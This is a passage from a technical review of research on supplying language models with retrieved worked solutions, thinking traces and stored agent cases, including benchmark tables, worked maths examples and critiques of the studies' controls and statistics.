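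This could just as well count as copying, because a ban on neighbouring pairs was the rule in the retrieved problem. A physics question separates the two failures better. The task is to find how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. The retrieved solution takes three steps:

- find the particle's lifetime at rest
- multiply it by γ, the particle's energy divided by its rest energy, because a moving particle lives longer
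- multiply the result by the particle's speed

The target needs the same steps, but the model left out the second one. For a particle whose energy is ten times its rest energy, the answer would be ten times too small.

The cases, which Wang and colleagues picked by hand, show that both failures happen but not how often. The traces still had some use, since Insight-to-Solve, a method that first extracts general advice from the example, usually beat zero-shot prompting.

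### Do strong models ignore examples or follow them too closely?

The two studies seem to disagree, since a model can't be misled by solutions it ignores. But Cheng and colleagues tested ordinary models on fairly easy problems with mostly short solutions in the prompt, while Wang and colleagues tested reasoning models on hard problems with long traces. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks.

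Suppose that examples turn f wrong answers into right ones and b right answers into wrong ones, out of n problems. Then

S − Z = (f − b) / n

Accuracy stays the same if a model ignores its examples, but also if the examples fix as many answers as they spoil. Cheng and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight. Only 91 problems were wrong both times, so the examples fixed 92 answers and spoiled 91, changing the result on about one problem in seven.

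Cheng and colleagues regard this as background variation. Some of it probably is, since even a trivial change to a prompt can alter the steps a model takes in a long calculation. Still, the average score can't show that a model ignores its examples. The losses that Wang and colleagues found could come from the same process, with b larger than f.

Experiments that change the examples while keeping the target problems fixed are more informative. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same 16 solved geometry problems in two orders. GPT-5.2 got 80.4% of the target problems right when the subject changed gradually from one example to the next, and 72.7% when it changed abruptly. The difference, about 37 problems out of 479, is hard to explain if GPT-5.2 ignored the examples. With 64 or 128 examples, the gap shrank to less than a percentage point.

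Their test of the solutions gives more support to Cheng and colleagues. They kept every question and answer but used the first example's solution for all the examples. The table shows geometry accuracy for two small Qwen3 reasoning models.

| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | All the same | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.2% | 73.1% |
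| Qwen3-14B | All the same | 67.0% | 70.6% |

With 16 examples, the wrong solutions did no harm. With 128, they reduced the number of problems solved by 6 and 12, which Chung and colleagues take as evidence that the models learn procedures from the examples. This evidence is modest, because Qwen3-8B still had most of its gain from additional examples when nearly all the solutions were paired with the wrong problem.

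Larger models seem less vulnerable to long traces than the models Wang and colleagues used. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) retrieved three whole traces for each target from a case base that was about 90% mathematics.

| Model | AIME 2025–2026, no traces | With three traces | GPQA Diamond, no traces | With three traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
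| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 76.3% |

All three models lost a little on the science questions. Results on AIME were mixed. The weakest model gained 20 points, while GPT-OSS-120B lost the equivalent of three of the 60 problems. Random passages from general sources such as Wikipedia lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by the same amount, so its loss may have come from the extra text rather than the resemblance between the problems. Whole traces were also a poor format, since shorter pieces of them raised all three models' scores on both tests.

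*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) reports that models given documents often dropped their own workable line of reasoning and then failed to build a new one from the documents. This resembles the failures that Wang and colleagues describe, although the documents were not solved cases.

### When the most similar problem needs another method

Chung and colleagues found that the most similar examples are not always the best ones to retrieve, which is the most awkward result for anyone building a retriever. For each target, they compared the examples with the most similar questions, those with the least similar, and an unselected set. The most similar examples did best when the model had to sort bank customers' requests into 77 categories, but they did worse than the other sets on geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels. This held for both ordinary and reasoning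 models.

In the newer tests, similar worked examples did worse than random ones (S − R was negative). In 2022, by contrast, the nearest examples beat random ones by about two points in Ye and colleagues' tests on school mathematics. The newer tests use harder problems, where similar questions are more likely to need different methods.

One of their geometry problems shows how. A right-angled triangle XYZ has legs XY = 60 and XZ = 80, and W is the point on the longest side where a perpendicular from X meets it. The task is to find WZ. The longest side is

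YZ = √(60² + 80²) = 100

The small triangle XZW has the same shape as the whole triangle, so WZ/80 = 80/100, and WZ = 64.

The similar example also has a diagram of right-angled triangles and asks for a length. But each of its three triangles has a 60° angle, so the shorter side next to that angle is half the longest side. The solution halves 24 to get 12, then halves 12 to get 6. The target has no 60° angle, so halving its sides doesn't help solve it. An embedding of the question captures surface features, here the right-angled triangles and labelled points, but misses the relation that determines the method.

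The retriever in this study embedded only the questions, as most do. A different embedding might have found a better match, so the result is stronger evidence against choosing examples with similar wording than against using similar problems in general.

### Solutions a model writes for itself

Qin and colleagues' finding about irrelevant precedents suggests that something other than subject matter makes a worked example useful. Chung and colleagues found that one such factor may be who wrote the solution. On number theory, Qwen3-14B scored 86.3% with 16 solutions from the dataset and 89.3% with its own solutions to the same problems. With 128 examples, it scored 91.2% and 94.4%, respectively.

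Llama 3.1 8B's own solutions helped it more than the dataset's, even when its answers were wrong. On geometry, it scored 35.6% with 16 of its own solutions, all of which had reached the wrong answer, and 23.6% with 16 correct solutions from the dataset. Chung and colleagues' explanation is that a model finds its own solutions easier to understand.

Their results with solutions by a stronger model only partly fit this explanation. With 16 examples on number theory, Qwen3-8B did better with solutions by Qwen3-14B (86.3%) than with its own (83.6%). With 128 examples, it did better with its own (88.5% versus 81.2%). If ease of understanding were all that mattered, it should have done better with its own solutions both times.

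Another possible explanation is that models imitate the length of the solutions they are shown. Solutions in a dataset are often terse because they were written for people, and a model that copies this style may skip steps it needs. Cheng and colleagues noticed that one of their models, Ministral-8B, seemed to pick up overly simple reasoning from its examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by the Alice AI team at Yandex, reports a similar problem in tests of several recent *base models*, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Longer worked examples generally raised the models' scores on 500 problems from MATH. But on harder problems, examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the team ran AIME and similar tests without examples.

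This would explain why short examples help a model that would otherwise write no steps, as in 2022, do nothing for one that already writes about as many steps as the problem needs, and hold back one that would have reasoned for much longer. It does not explain the losses from R1's traces, which are long.

### Models from the past year

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is the newest model in the study by Chung and colleagues. In the original order, raising the number of examples from 16 to 128 increased its accuracy from 80.5% to 85.7% on the detective questions and from 89.6% to 91.5% on number theory. Its accuracy on geometry went from 76.0% to 75.8%. The detective questions depend on following a long story, so the model may still learn something from examples there.

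But these figures have no zero-shot baseline. They show that 128 examples can be better than 16, but not whether GPT-5.2 would have done as well with none. The missing baseline also weakens the claim by Chung and colleagues that reasoning models benefit from many worked solutions. Qwen3-14B improved by seven points on geometry between 16 and 128 examples, but all of the improvement came after 64, and its accuracy on the detective questions fell from 76.0% to 72.7%.

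Some recent base models still depend on examples. Yandex's Alice AI team found that its own model and two others could solve hard mathematics problems without examples when given many attempts. The base versions of GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse under the same conditions, although DeepSeek's model is more than three times the size of Yandex's.

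## Turning a solved case into usable guidance

Older case-based programs adapted a past solution in a separate step. A language model with a worked solution in its prompt has to decide which parts apply while it solves the target, and reasoning models often did this badly in the tests above. Three recent methods separate adapting from solving again. They adapt the past solution just before the model starts on the target, long before any target arrives, or after the model has drafted an answer.

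### Extracting the method, then hiding the solution

After finding that unmodified thinking traces lowered accuracy, Wang and colleagues designed a method called Insight-to-Solve. It retrieves one solved case and calls the model three times:

1. The model compares the stored question with the target. It does not see the old solution, and the prompt tells it not to solve the target yet.
2. The model reads the old solution and lists the techniques that are likely to transfer.
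3. The model solves the target with the comparison and the list in its prompt, but without the old solution.

Write x for the target, x′ for the stored question and z′ for the stored reasoning. The calls produce a comparison c, a list of insights a and new reasoning z:

c from (x, x′)

a from (x, x′, c, z′)

z from (x, x′, c, a)

In the second call, the model sees z′ but not the old solution, so it can reuse a step from that solution only if the step is on the list. The comparison should keep the model from treating two similar problems as identical. For the two problems above about the digits 1 to 8, a good comparison would show that only the target involves divisibility.

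In one physics question, the model had to find the probability of a measurement result in quantum mechanics. Unaided, it squared a projection and took the result as the probability. With the list of insights, which included scaling the state to length 1 before squaring, it got the right answer, 1/3. Scaling matters because the squared projection of an unscaled state can be greater than 1, for example 2, and must be divided by the state's squared length to give a probability.

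GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, improved from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME 2025, or about four more of the 30 problems, averaged over five runs. The small 2024 reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, or less than one problem.

Three calls also give a model more computation than one. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the method with a majority vote over three unaided attempts. In a longer version, the model repeatedly proposes changes to its reasoning, checks them and revises. They compared this version with a vote over 32 attempts. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025.

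| Model | Unaided | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |

The vote of three recovers between a third and almost four fifths of the gain without any retrieved case. The remaining gain is less than one problem per model. On GPQA Diamond, Insight-to-Solve beat the vote by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. On AIME, the 14-billion-parameter model did better when it criticised and revised its own answer without a case (56.7%) than with plain Insight-to-Solve, but the other two models did worse.

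GPT-4.1 had the largest gain, 14 points, but the comparison with voting leaves it out, so its gain is the least explained. Some of it may come from making a model that normally answers briefly write much more. There was also no test with a randomly chosen case to show whether the insights have to come from a similar problem.

### Rewriting the traces in advance

Insight-to-Solve repeats its work for every target, whereas Arabzadeh and colleagues adapted their cases once, before seeing any target. They started with 59,000 problems and a Gemini model's thinking traces for them. For each target, a retriever adds the three closest adapted texts to the prompt, with an instruction to use any helpful hints and strategies.

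The traces were stored in five forms. Two kept the original text, either whole or split into 512-token pieces. For the other three, a small model rewrote each trace as a procedure of at most seven steps, a summary of the key ideas, or a list of likely errors and how to check for them. Rewriting the whole case base in all three ways cost $64.74.

One stored problem says that n coins are tossed, that the probability of at most one tail is 3/16, and asks for n. The probability of no tails is 1/2ⁿ and that of exactly one is n/2ⁿ, so

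(n + 1)/2ⁿ = 3/16

which holds for n = 5, since 6/32 = 3/16. The whole trace takes 3,867 tokens to get there. The version in steps takes 391: set up the equation, try whole numbers, and note that the left side shrinks as n grows, so there is no second solution. The list of errors takes 630 tokens and warns against leaving out the factor n or assuming without proof that the solution is unique.

The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 and 2026 together, with two collections of web text for comparison.

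| Retrieved text | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Whole traces | 86.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 512-token pieces | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Steps | 91.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| Key ideas | 88.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Likely errors | 93.3% | 81.7% | 76.7% |
| GitHub pages | 91.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| Mathematical web pages | 85.0% | 63.3% | 45.0% |

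Every shorter form beat no retrieval for all three models, which whole traces did not. Most of this gain comes from shortening. GPT-OSS-120B did best with raw pieces, and no rewritten form beat them for all three models. Rewriting mattered more clearly for four smaller open models on MATH. Raw pieces slightly raised the scores of two and lowered those of the other two, while pieces rewritten as steps raised all four scores by 6.8 to 13.6 points over no retrieval.

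Web text had inconsistent effects. GitHub pages helped GPT-5 as much as the pieces of traces did, while pages about mathematics lowered all three models' scores. Pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA from 70.7% to 34.3%. A drop that large seems more likely to come from answers the grading program could not use than from misleading science.

Traces could do similar damage, depending on which model wrote them. Arabzadeh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B solve the same 59,000 problems and used its traces instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored 45.0% on AIME, worse than with no retrieval, and GPT-5 fell from 83.8% to 52.0% on GPQA. So the gains depend on the particular collection of traces as much as on the method.

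### Three problems out of sixty

GPT-5 solved 52 of the 60 AIME problems without retrieval, 55 with pieces of traces and 56 with the lists of errors. The gain of four could be chance. Even in the most favourable case, where the lists corrected four answers and spoiled none, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight (2 × (1/2)⁴) if each were equally likely to help or hurt. The lists were also the best of five forms for this model, which makes a chance gain more likely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain, from 32 problems to 50, is much too large to be explained by chance.

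Arabzadeh and colleagues say they averaged eight attempts per problem, which would make the small gains more trustworthy, but the scores don't appear to be such averages. An average over 480 attempts, eight for each of 60 problems, can be any multiple of 1/480, and only one in eight of those is also a multiple of 1/60. Yet all 45 AIME scores in the main comparison are multiples of 1/60, as they would be if each problem counted once, as right or wrong.

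The limit on the length of answers raises a different doubt. Each model could write at most about 16,000 tokens per answer. One AIME problem calls two sets of whole numbers "cousins" if they have no number in common and one can pair up their members so that each pair differs by 1. It asks how small a set with exactly 4,040 cousins can be. A run of k numbers spaced two apart has k + 1 cousins, and separate runs multiply the possibilities. Since

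4,040 = 2 · 2 · 2 · 5 · 101

the smallest set has 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 100 = 107 members. Without retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash started correctly, but all eight of its attempts broke off in mid-sentence. With lists of errors in the prompt, it solved the problem in seven of eight attempts.

Arabzadeh and colleagues attribute this to targeted guidance. But the retrieved lists, at least in the shortened form they print, contain general advice about sets, such as testing a claim on concrete examples, and not the idea of multiplying the possibilities. The lists may have helped mostly by getting the model to an answer before it reached its token limit.

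The costs partly support this explanation. GPT-5's average cost per question over three tests fell by about 15% with rewritten traces, even though the prompts were longer, so its answers must have been shorter. But the cost rose for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had by far the largest gain. Running the unaided models again with a limit of 64,000 tokens would help test the explanation. If their scores rose to the level reached with retrieval, the retrieved text had mainly helped by saving space.

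### Showing a case after the first draft

ThinkRetrieve, the method of Singh and colleagues, lets the model think first and shows it a case afterwards:

1. The model reasons about the target until it signals that it has finished thinking.
2. The program makes it state a draft answer.
3. The retriever embeds the target together with the draft, and finds the stored problem and solution closest to them.
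4. The program reopens the model's thinking and inserts this case, with a line telling it to check its work against a similar question.
5. The model continues, and the cycle repeats until the thinking and the inserted cases together use up a fixed budget of tokens. Then it gives its final answer.

If x is the target and y the current draft, the program picks the case (q, a) that maximises

cos(embedding of (x, y), embedding of (q, a))

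A model that never stops on its own gets a case after a fixed number of tokens. With a budget of 12,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B received an average of 9.6 cases per problem on a test from MATH.

In one probability problem, the model's draft answer was 1/6, and it confirmed this wrong answer when the program only made it think for longer. After the program inserted a similar solved problem, the model made a counting distinction it had missed and corrected the answer to 1/3.

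Singh and colleagues compared the method with four others on AIME 2025. In "longer thinking", the program makes the model continue whenever it stops but shows it nothing new. The random cases go into the thinking the same way as the similar ones.

| Model | Ordinary thinking | Longer thinking | Similar cases up front | Random cases inserted | Similar cases inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 25.6% | 30.0% |
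| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.4% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17.8% | 31.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.3% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8% | 68.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| Average | 37.5% | 42.0% | 37.8% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

These controls are better than those for the other two methods. On average, inserting similar cases scores 10.0 points higher than ordinary thinking. Longer thinking accounts for 4.4 of those points, interrupting it with any case adds 0.9, and choosing a similar case adds 4.6. So similarity seems to help here, at least for small models. For Qwen3-4B, the advantage over random cases is one answer out of 90 (30 problems, three runs).

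The scores are each method's best over several token budgets, which makes them somewhat too high. If a method's true accuracy is the same at six budgets and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the six will be 3.8 points too high on average. This inflates the scores for longer thinking and inserted cases, but probably not for ordinary thinking, which ends when the model stops on its own. The gain of 10.0 points is therefore the least reliable of these differences.

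Singh and colleagues conclude that cases have to be supplied during the reasoning, because similar cases placed up front did no better than ordinary thinking. But the models with cases up front apparently did not get the extra rounds of thinking, since their scores are close to those for ordinary thinking throughout. A fair test of timing would place the same cases up front and then make the model think for just as long.

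A breakdown by problem also suggests that retrieval was not the only cause of the improvement. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, ThinkRetrieve corrected 15.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers and spoiled 3.5%, compared with longer thinking. But it inserted an average of only 0.1 cases per problem, so at most about a tenth of the problems received one. At least roughly a third of the corrections must therefore have had another cause, perhaps the separate request for a draft answer. Including the draft in the search made little difference. On 500 problems from MATH, Qwen3-1.7B scored 91.0% with it and 90.2% without it, a difference of four problems.

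### Near-duplicates and leaked answers

Near-duplicates of new problems are useful in a company's files, but they can undermine a test of whether a method can transfer a solution, because a model can succeed by copying. Singh and colleagues started with about 600,000 synthetic mathematics problems and removed exact copies of test questions, as well as any problem with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to a test question. The heptagon problem described earlier was among those removed. This left 309,609 cases.

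The remaining cases can still be close. One test question says that

sin⁷x = a sin 7x + b sin 5x + c sin 3x + d sin x

for every x, and asks for d. A case with a similarity of 0.898 asks for the coefficients in sin³x = c sin 3x + d sin x. For any odd power n, the coefficient of sin x is the number of ways to choose (n − 1)/2 things from n, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. That gives 3/4 for the stored case and 35/64 for the target. The method carries over completely and the answer does not, which is what one would want from a precedent.

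As a further control, Singh and colleagues blocked every case whose final answer matched the target's correct answer. This removed between 200 and about 6,000 cases per target, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The result is of limited use because a separate check had already found that none of the first cases inserted shared the target's answer, so the block could only have changed later insertions.

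Blocking matching answers also doesn't stop a model from copying procedures. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) gives an idea of how much copied procedures can contribute. Models that saw ten worked solutions to the same kind of scientific task as the target, with the formula and the full derivation, got 98.6% to 99.7% right, depending on the field. When the worked solutions were for other tasks in the same field, accuracy was 62.2% to 85.6%. The higher scores show that a model can put new numbers into a formula it has just read. That is useful in practice, but a benchmark score obtained this way depends mostly on whether the case library contains the formula.

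Arabzadeh and colleagues checked for leaks by counting shared sequences of 13 tokens. They removed a stored item if the shared sequences made up more than 5% of the distinct sequences in the two texts. This works for texts of similar length but could miss a question copied into a long trace. If we count words instead of tokens for simplicity, a 60-word question contains 48 such sequences, and an average trace of 1,641 words contains 1,629. Even if the trace repeated the whole question, the overlap would be 48/1,629, or about 3%. The AIME problems are better protected by their dates, because they appeared after the collections of stored problems.

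### Confident errors

Inserted cases make a model's answers more consistent. Singh and colleagues sampled several final answers from Qwen3-1.7B for each of a set of hard MATH problems and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. Average entropy fell from 1.51 with longer thinking to 0.96 with ThinkRetrieve, which is roughly like going from answers spread evenly over 4.5 possibilities to answers spread over 2.6. Accuracy rose from 33% to 47%, so much of the new agreement was on correct answers.

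Singh and colleagues report that if a stored case resembles the target but its solution differs in one decisive respect, the model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. The heptagon problem would be such a case if it were still on file. Engineers often run a model several times and trust an answer that recurs, but a wrong answer can pass this check when every run includes a misleading case.

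### Form and timing

The obvious difference between these gains and the earlier losses is the length of the traces. Three whole R1 traces filled about two thirds of the space the models had, while three rewritten traces total only 700 to 1,400 words. They also leave out most of the original model's abandoned ideas.

Length cannot be the only reason. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, tried several forms of guidance from one collection of R1 traces. When the prompt began with the first 256 tokens of each of the three closest traces, fewer than 800 tokens in total, Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 58.6% to 40.8%. A short summary of the closest trace did almost as badly, at 42.9%. The opening of a thinking trace often restates the problem, so the excerpts may have contained little of use, but that does not explain the low score with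 the summary.

Their own method splits each trace into the smaller questions it answers and stores a general procedure of about 200 tokens for each, such as how to convert a number from another base. When the model starts to think, an inserted sentence makes it name the basic problem it needs to solve, and the program adds a matching procedure at that point. With this method, Qwen3-32B reached 76.7%.

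The method also samples several answers and favours the shorter ones, which tend to be right more often. Across three models and six tests, average accuracy was 50.0% with neither selection nor retrieval and 53.3% with selection alone. Adding the retrieved procedures raised it by another 4.7 points, to 58.0%.

Placing text inside the model's thinking is not enough by itself to improve its score. When Wu and colleagues inserted general-purpose problem-solving templates there, Qwen3-32B scored 48.3% or 50.0%, depending on the set of templates, which is lower than with no added text. Ordinary pages from a Google search, placed before the question, raised its score to 76.7%, the same as with the procedures. That result is hard to explain by form or timing, although the other two models gained at most three points from the same kind of search.

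What the text says about the target problem probably matters more than where it appears in the prompt. To test how much good advice could help, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a short hint for each target problem without revealing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 16.7 points on AIME 2024 from hints about method and 9.6 from hints about relevant facts. QwQ-32B, a stronger model, lost 2.3 and 1.3 points, respectively. If advice written for the exact problem doesn't help a model, advice retrieved from a different problem is unlikely to help it.

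Timing could still matter in ThinkRetrieve. A model that already has a draft can check it against a case, whereas a model that reads the case first may base its whole approach on it. That would explain why even random cases did little harm when they came late. Wu and colleagues insert their procedures at the very start of the thinking, before any draft exists, so their gains need a different explanation.

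Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*. They had a model condense solved problems into short cards listing when a method applies, what to do, what to avoid and what to check. They compared the cards with other forms of the same material on 500 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy for a model from ByteDance's Doubao family and for GPT-OSS-120B.

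| Retrieved text | Doubao | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 90.6% |
| Solved examples | 92.0% | 87.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| Free-form summaries | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Cards, from a library of 2,500 | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| Cards, from a library of 93,000 | 92.6% | 91.2% |

Only one of the ten combinations did better than using no retrieval, by three problems out of 500. Library size affected GPT-OSS-120B's results more than the form of the text did, presumably because a larger library is more likely to contain a relevant card.

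Zhao and colleagues also tested five models on 120 competition problems, including AIME 2025 and 2026, with cards made from a separate collection of contest problems. They ran each problem 32 times without a card and eight times with one, so luck affected the results much less than in a single run over 60 problems. The average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.11 points to a gain of 1.88. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.50 points, less than the 3.4 to 6.7 points that Arabzadeh and colleagues report for the same model with their shorter forms. The two set-ups retrieve different numbers of texts from different collections, but Zhao and colleagues measured their smaller effect more precisely.

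The cards did more to reduce token use. On the competition problems, four of the five models wrote between 5% and 18% fewer tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 9% more. Zhao and colleagues report larger reductions elsewhere, including 59% for Doubao in mathematics, but there the prompt with the card also told the model to keep its reasoning short. In their programming test, which had no such instruction, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 15% fewer tokens with five cards in its prompt, and its accuracy went from 72.0% to 71.7%.

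## Storing new cases and learning from them

In almost all the tests above, the case base was complete before the first target arrived. The older programs added to their case bases as they worked, and some recent *agents* do the same. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, and uses the result to choose the next one. It can keep a record of each finished task and search these records when a new task arrives.

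The agent attempts a task, gets feedback, and uses a rule to decide whether to store the attempt for later retrieval. Feedback is usually the hardest part to get. An agent that builds prediction models can get it by measuring their errors on held-out data. A refund desk may hear about a wrong refusal if the guest complains, but few guests report a refund they should not have received.

### Data science with a growing case base

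Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DS-Agent*, describe an agent that goes through the whole cycle. It receives a dataset and a written task, and has to program a model that makes the required predictions. Its case base starts with material from Kaggle, a site that runs data science competitions: reports by winning teams and summaries of high-scoring programs. For each of 12 development tasks, the agent works as follows:

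1. A retriever finds the cases closest to the task description.
2. The language model ranks these cases by how useful they seem, given the results of its last attempt.
3. It plans an experiment based on the top case, writes the program, runs it and fixes any errors.
4. If the predictions are better than before, the agent stores the task description and the program as a new case.
5. It returns to step 2 until it has used up a fixed number of attempts.

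With GPT-4, the agent produced a working model in every run. Its average best rank among the systems compared was 2.08 (lower is better), compared with 2.58 without the re-ranking in step 2 and 3.41 without any cases. These figures may overstate the system's performance, because step 4 uses the test data to decide whether a program is an improvement.

The stored programs then served as the case base for 18 new tasks. Here the model saw the program from the most similar task and wrote its own in a single attempt, with no feedback. Guo and colleagues also tested the model with no example and with a randomly chosen program. The table shows the mean rank of the results, where lower is again better.

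| Model | No example | Random program | Most similar program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 45.3 | 39.4 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.8 | 35.0 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 12.7 |

The two OpenAI models benefited only from similar programs. A random program did not help GPT-4 and made GPT-3.5 worse, probably because the tasks involved text, time series or tables, and a program for one kind of data is little help with another. With the most similar program, 99% of GPT-4's programs ran on the first attempt, compared with at most 60% in the other two conditions. Giving GPT-3.5 more than one example quickly lowered its results. Guo and colleagues suggest that the task is to adapt one program, and that the others interfere.

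*Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) develops this design with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that a small company could run on its own hardware, although the tests used Google's hosted version. The main change is a stricter rule for storing cases. The program must run without errors, its log must contain a readable score, and the score must beat the best so far. The new case must also have a similarity below 0.92 to every stored case, unless it scores better than its nearest neighbour. Stocker's fifth "gate" only adds a description and never rejects a case. Attempts that fail either of the first two checks go into a separate store, and the agent retrieves them as warnings.

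Stocker tested the agent on two Kaggle competitions with and without retrieved cases, with four runs of eight rounds under each condition. On a classification task about the passengers of a fictional spaceship, accuracy averaged 81.5% with cases and 81.0% without. On a task about the properties of materials, the average error was slightly higher with cases (0.0632) than without (0.0608). Neither difference was statistically significant.

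Even the first attempts were hardly better with cases than without, although the case base already contained 30 successful solutions to each competition. Most of these solutions used the same standard family of methods, which a 2026 model would probably try unaided. On the materials task, the agent also improved less over the eight rounds with cases (1.4%, against 6.5% without). Stocker suggests that the old solutions may have kept the agent close to what had already worked, much as the fortress story narrowed the range of solutions that Gick and Holyoak's students proposed. The design is meant to let cases from one competition help with another, but this has not been tested.

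### Learning which cases to retrieve

A record of past attempts can also improve the search. In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an agent that answers questions by researching them on the web. GPT-4.1 plans the work, and another OpenAI model carries it out. Each stored case records a task, the plan and whether the answer was correct.

One version retrieves cases by similarity. Another trains a small network to estimate Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s with case c in its prompt. After each attempt, with r = 1 for a success and r = 0 for a failure, the network adjusts itself to reduce

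loss = −r · log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) · log(1 − Q(s, c))

If the network estimated 0.8, a success gives a loss of 0.22 and a failure gives a loss of 1.61, so a failure lowers the estimate much more than a success raises it. The agent then retrieves the cases with the highest Q. The language models' weights never change. This retriever needs only a verdict on each attempt, whereas the retriever of Rubin and colleagues needs the model's probabilities. The verdict is a crude signal because any case in the prompt looks useful when the task is easy.

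Over five passes through a collection of research questions, the agent with learned retrieval improved from 80.5% to 85.4%, while the same agent without cases improved from 78.7% to 84.5%. Most of the rise therefore had another cause, perhaps the repeated attempts at the same questions, although Zhou and colleagues present it as evidence that the agent learns by accumulating cases. By the last pass, similar cases added 0.4 points and learned retrieval another 0.6.

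A separate comparison on these questions shows a larger benefit. The average score from a grading model was 72.2% without cases, 77.9% with one, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32. The comparison did not include random cases. A single case produced most of the gain, and cases from four question sets also helped with three other sets, so the cases may mainly have shown GPT-4.1 what a good plan looks like.

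### How stored errors spread

An agent that stores its own mistakes may later retrieve and repeat them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied this in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini (*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, 2025). One wrote programs to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path of a car, and one identified attacks on network devices. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*.

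The correlation does not prove that the agents copied, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a second, more convincing experiment, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same cases but replaced the stored paths with correct ones, and its success rate rose at once. If the agent had been storing all its attempts, the gap between its success rates with and without the corrections widened as it continued. The reversed outcomes in the refund tests also changed later decisions, but the experimenters had introduced those errors, whereas the driving agent made its own.

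A made-up example shows how the errors build up. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time after seeing a correct past case and 30% of the time after seeing a wrong one. It stores every attempt and retrieves its cases from the previous batch. If a share x of that batch is correct, the share of correct answers in the next is

0.9 · x + 0.3 · (1 − x)

If the case base starts out perfect, the first batch is 90% correct, the second 84% and the third about 80%. Accuracy eventually settles at 75%. With a filter that keeps every correct attempt and removes half of the wrong ones, it would settle at about 85%.

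Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for adding and deleting cases. The table gives each agent's success rate in percent.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial cases | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion of unsuccessful cases | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
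| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion of unsuccessful cases | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing every new case was worse than storing none, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. The deletion rule removes a case once the agent has retrieved it several times and has done badly, on average, on those tasks. Deletion helped all three agents when the verdicts were accurate. When a language model gave the verdicts, deletion lowered the driving agent's score by 3 points and the network agent's by almost 8.

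Xiong and colleagues describe the check against the correct answer as human evaluation, but they simulated it with the benchmark's answers, so it made no errors. It also gave the agent far more information than the other rules did, because the case base accumulated hundreds of verified solutions. The table is therefore better evidence for the value of accurate feedback than for the value of selection itself. An organisation that can only check answers with another language model can expect results closer to those in the third and fourth rows.

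### Which cases to delete

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1972 Dennis Wilson (not the Wilson who measured regularity) proposed comparing each stored case with its nearest neighbours, for example the nearest three, and deleting the case if most of them have a different answer. The method needs no feedback.

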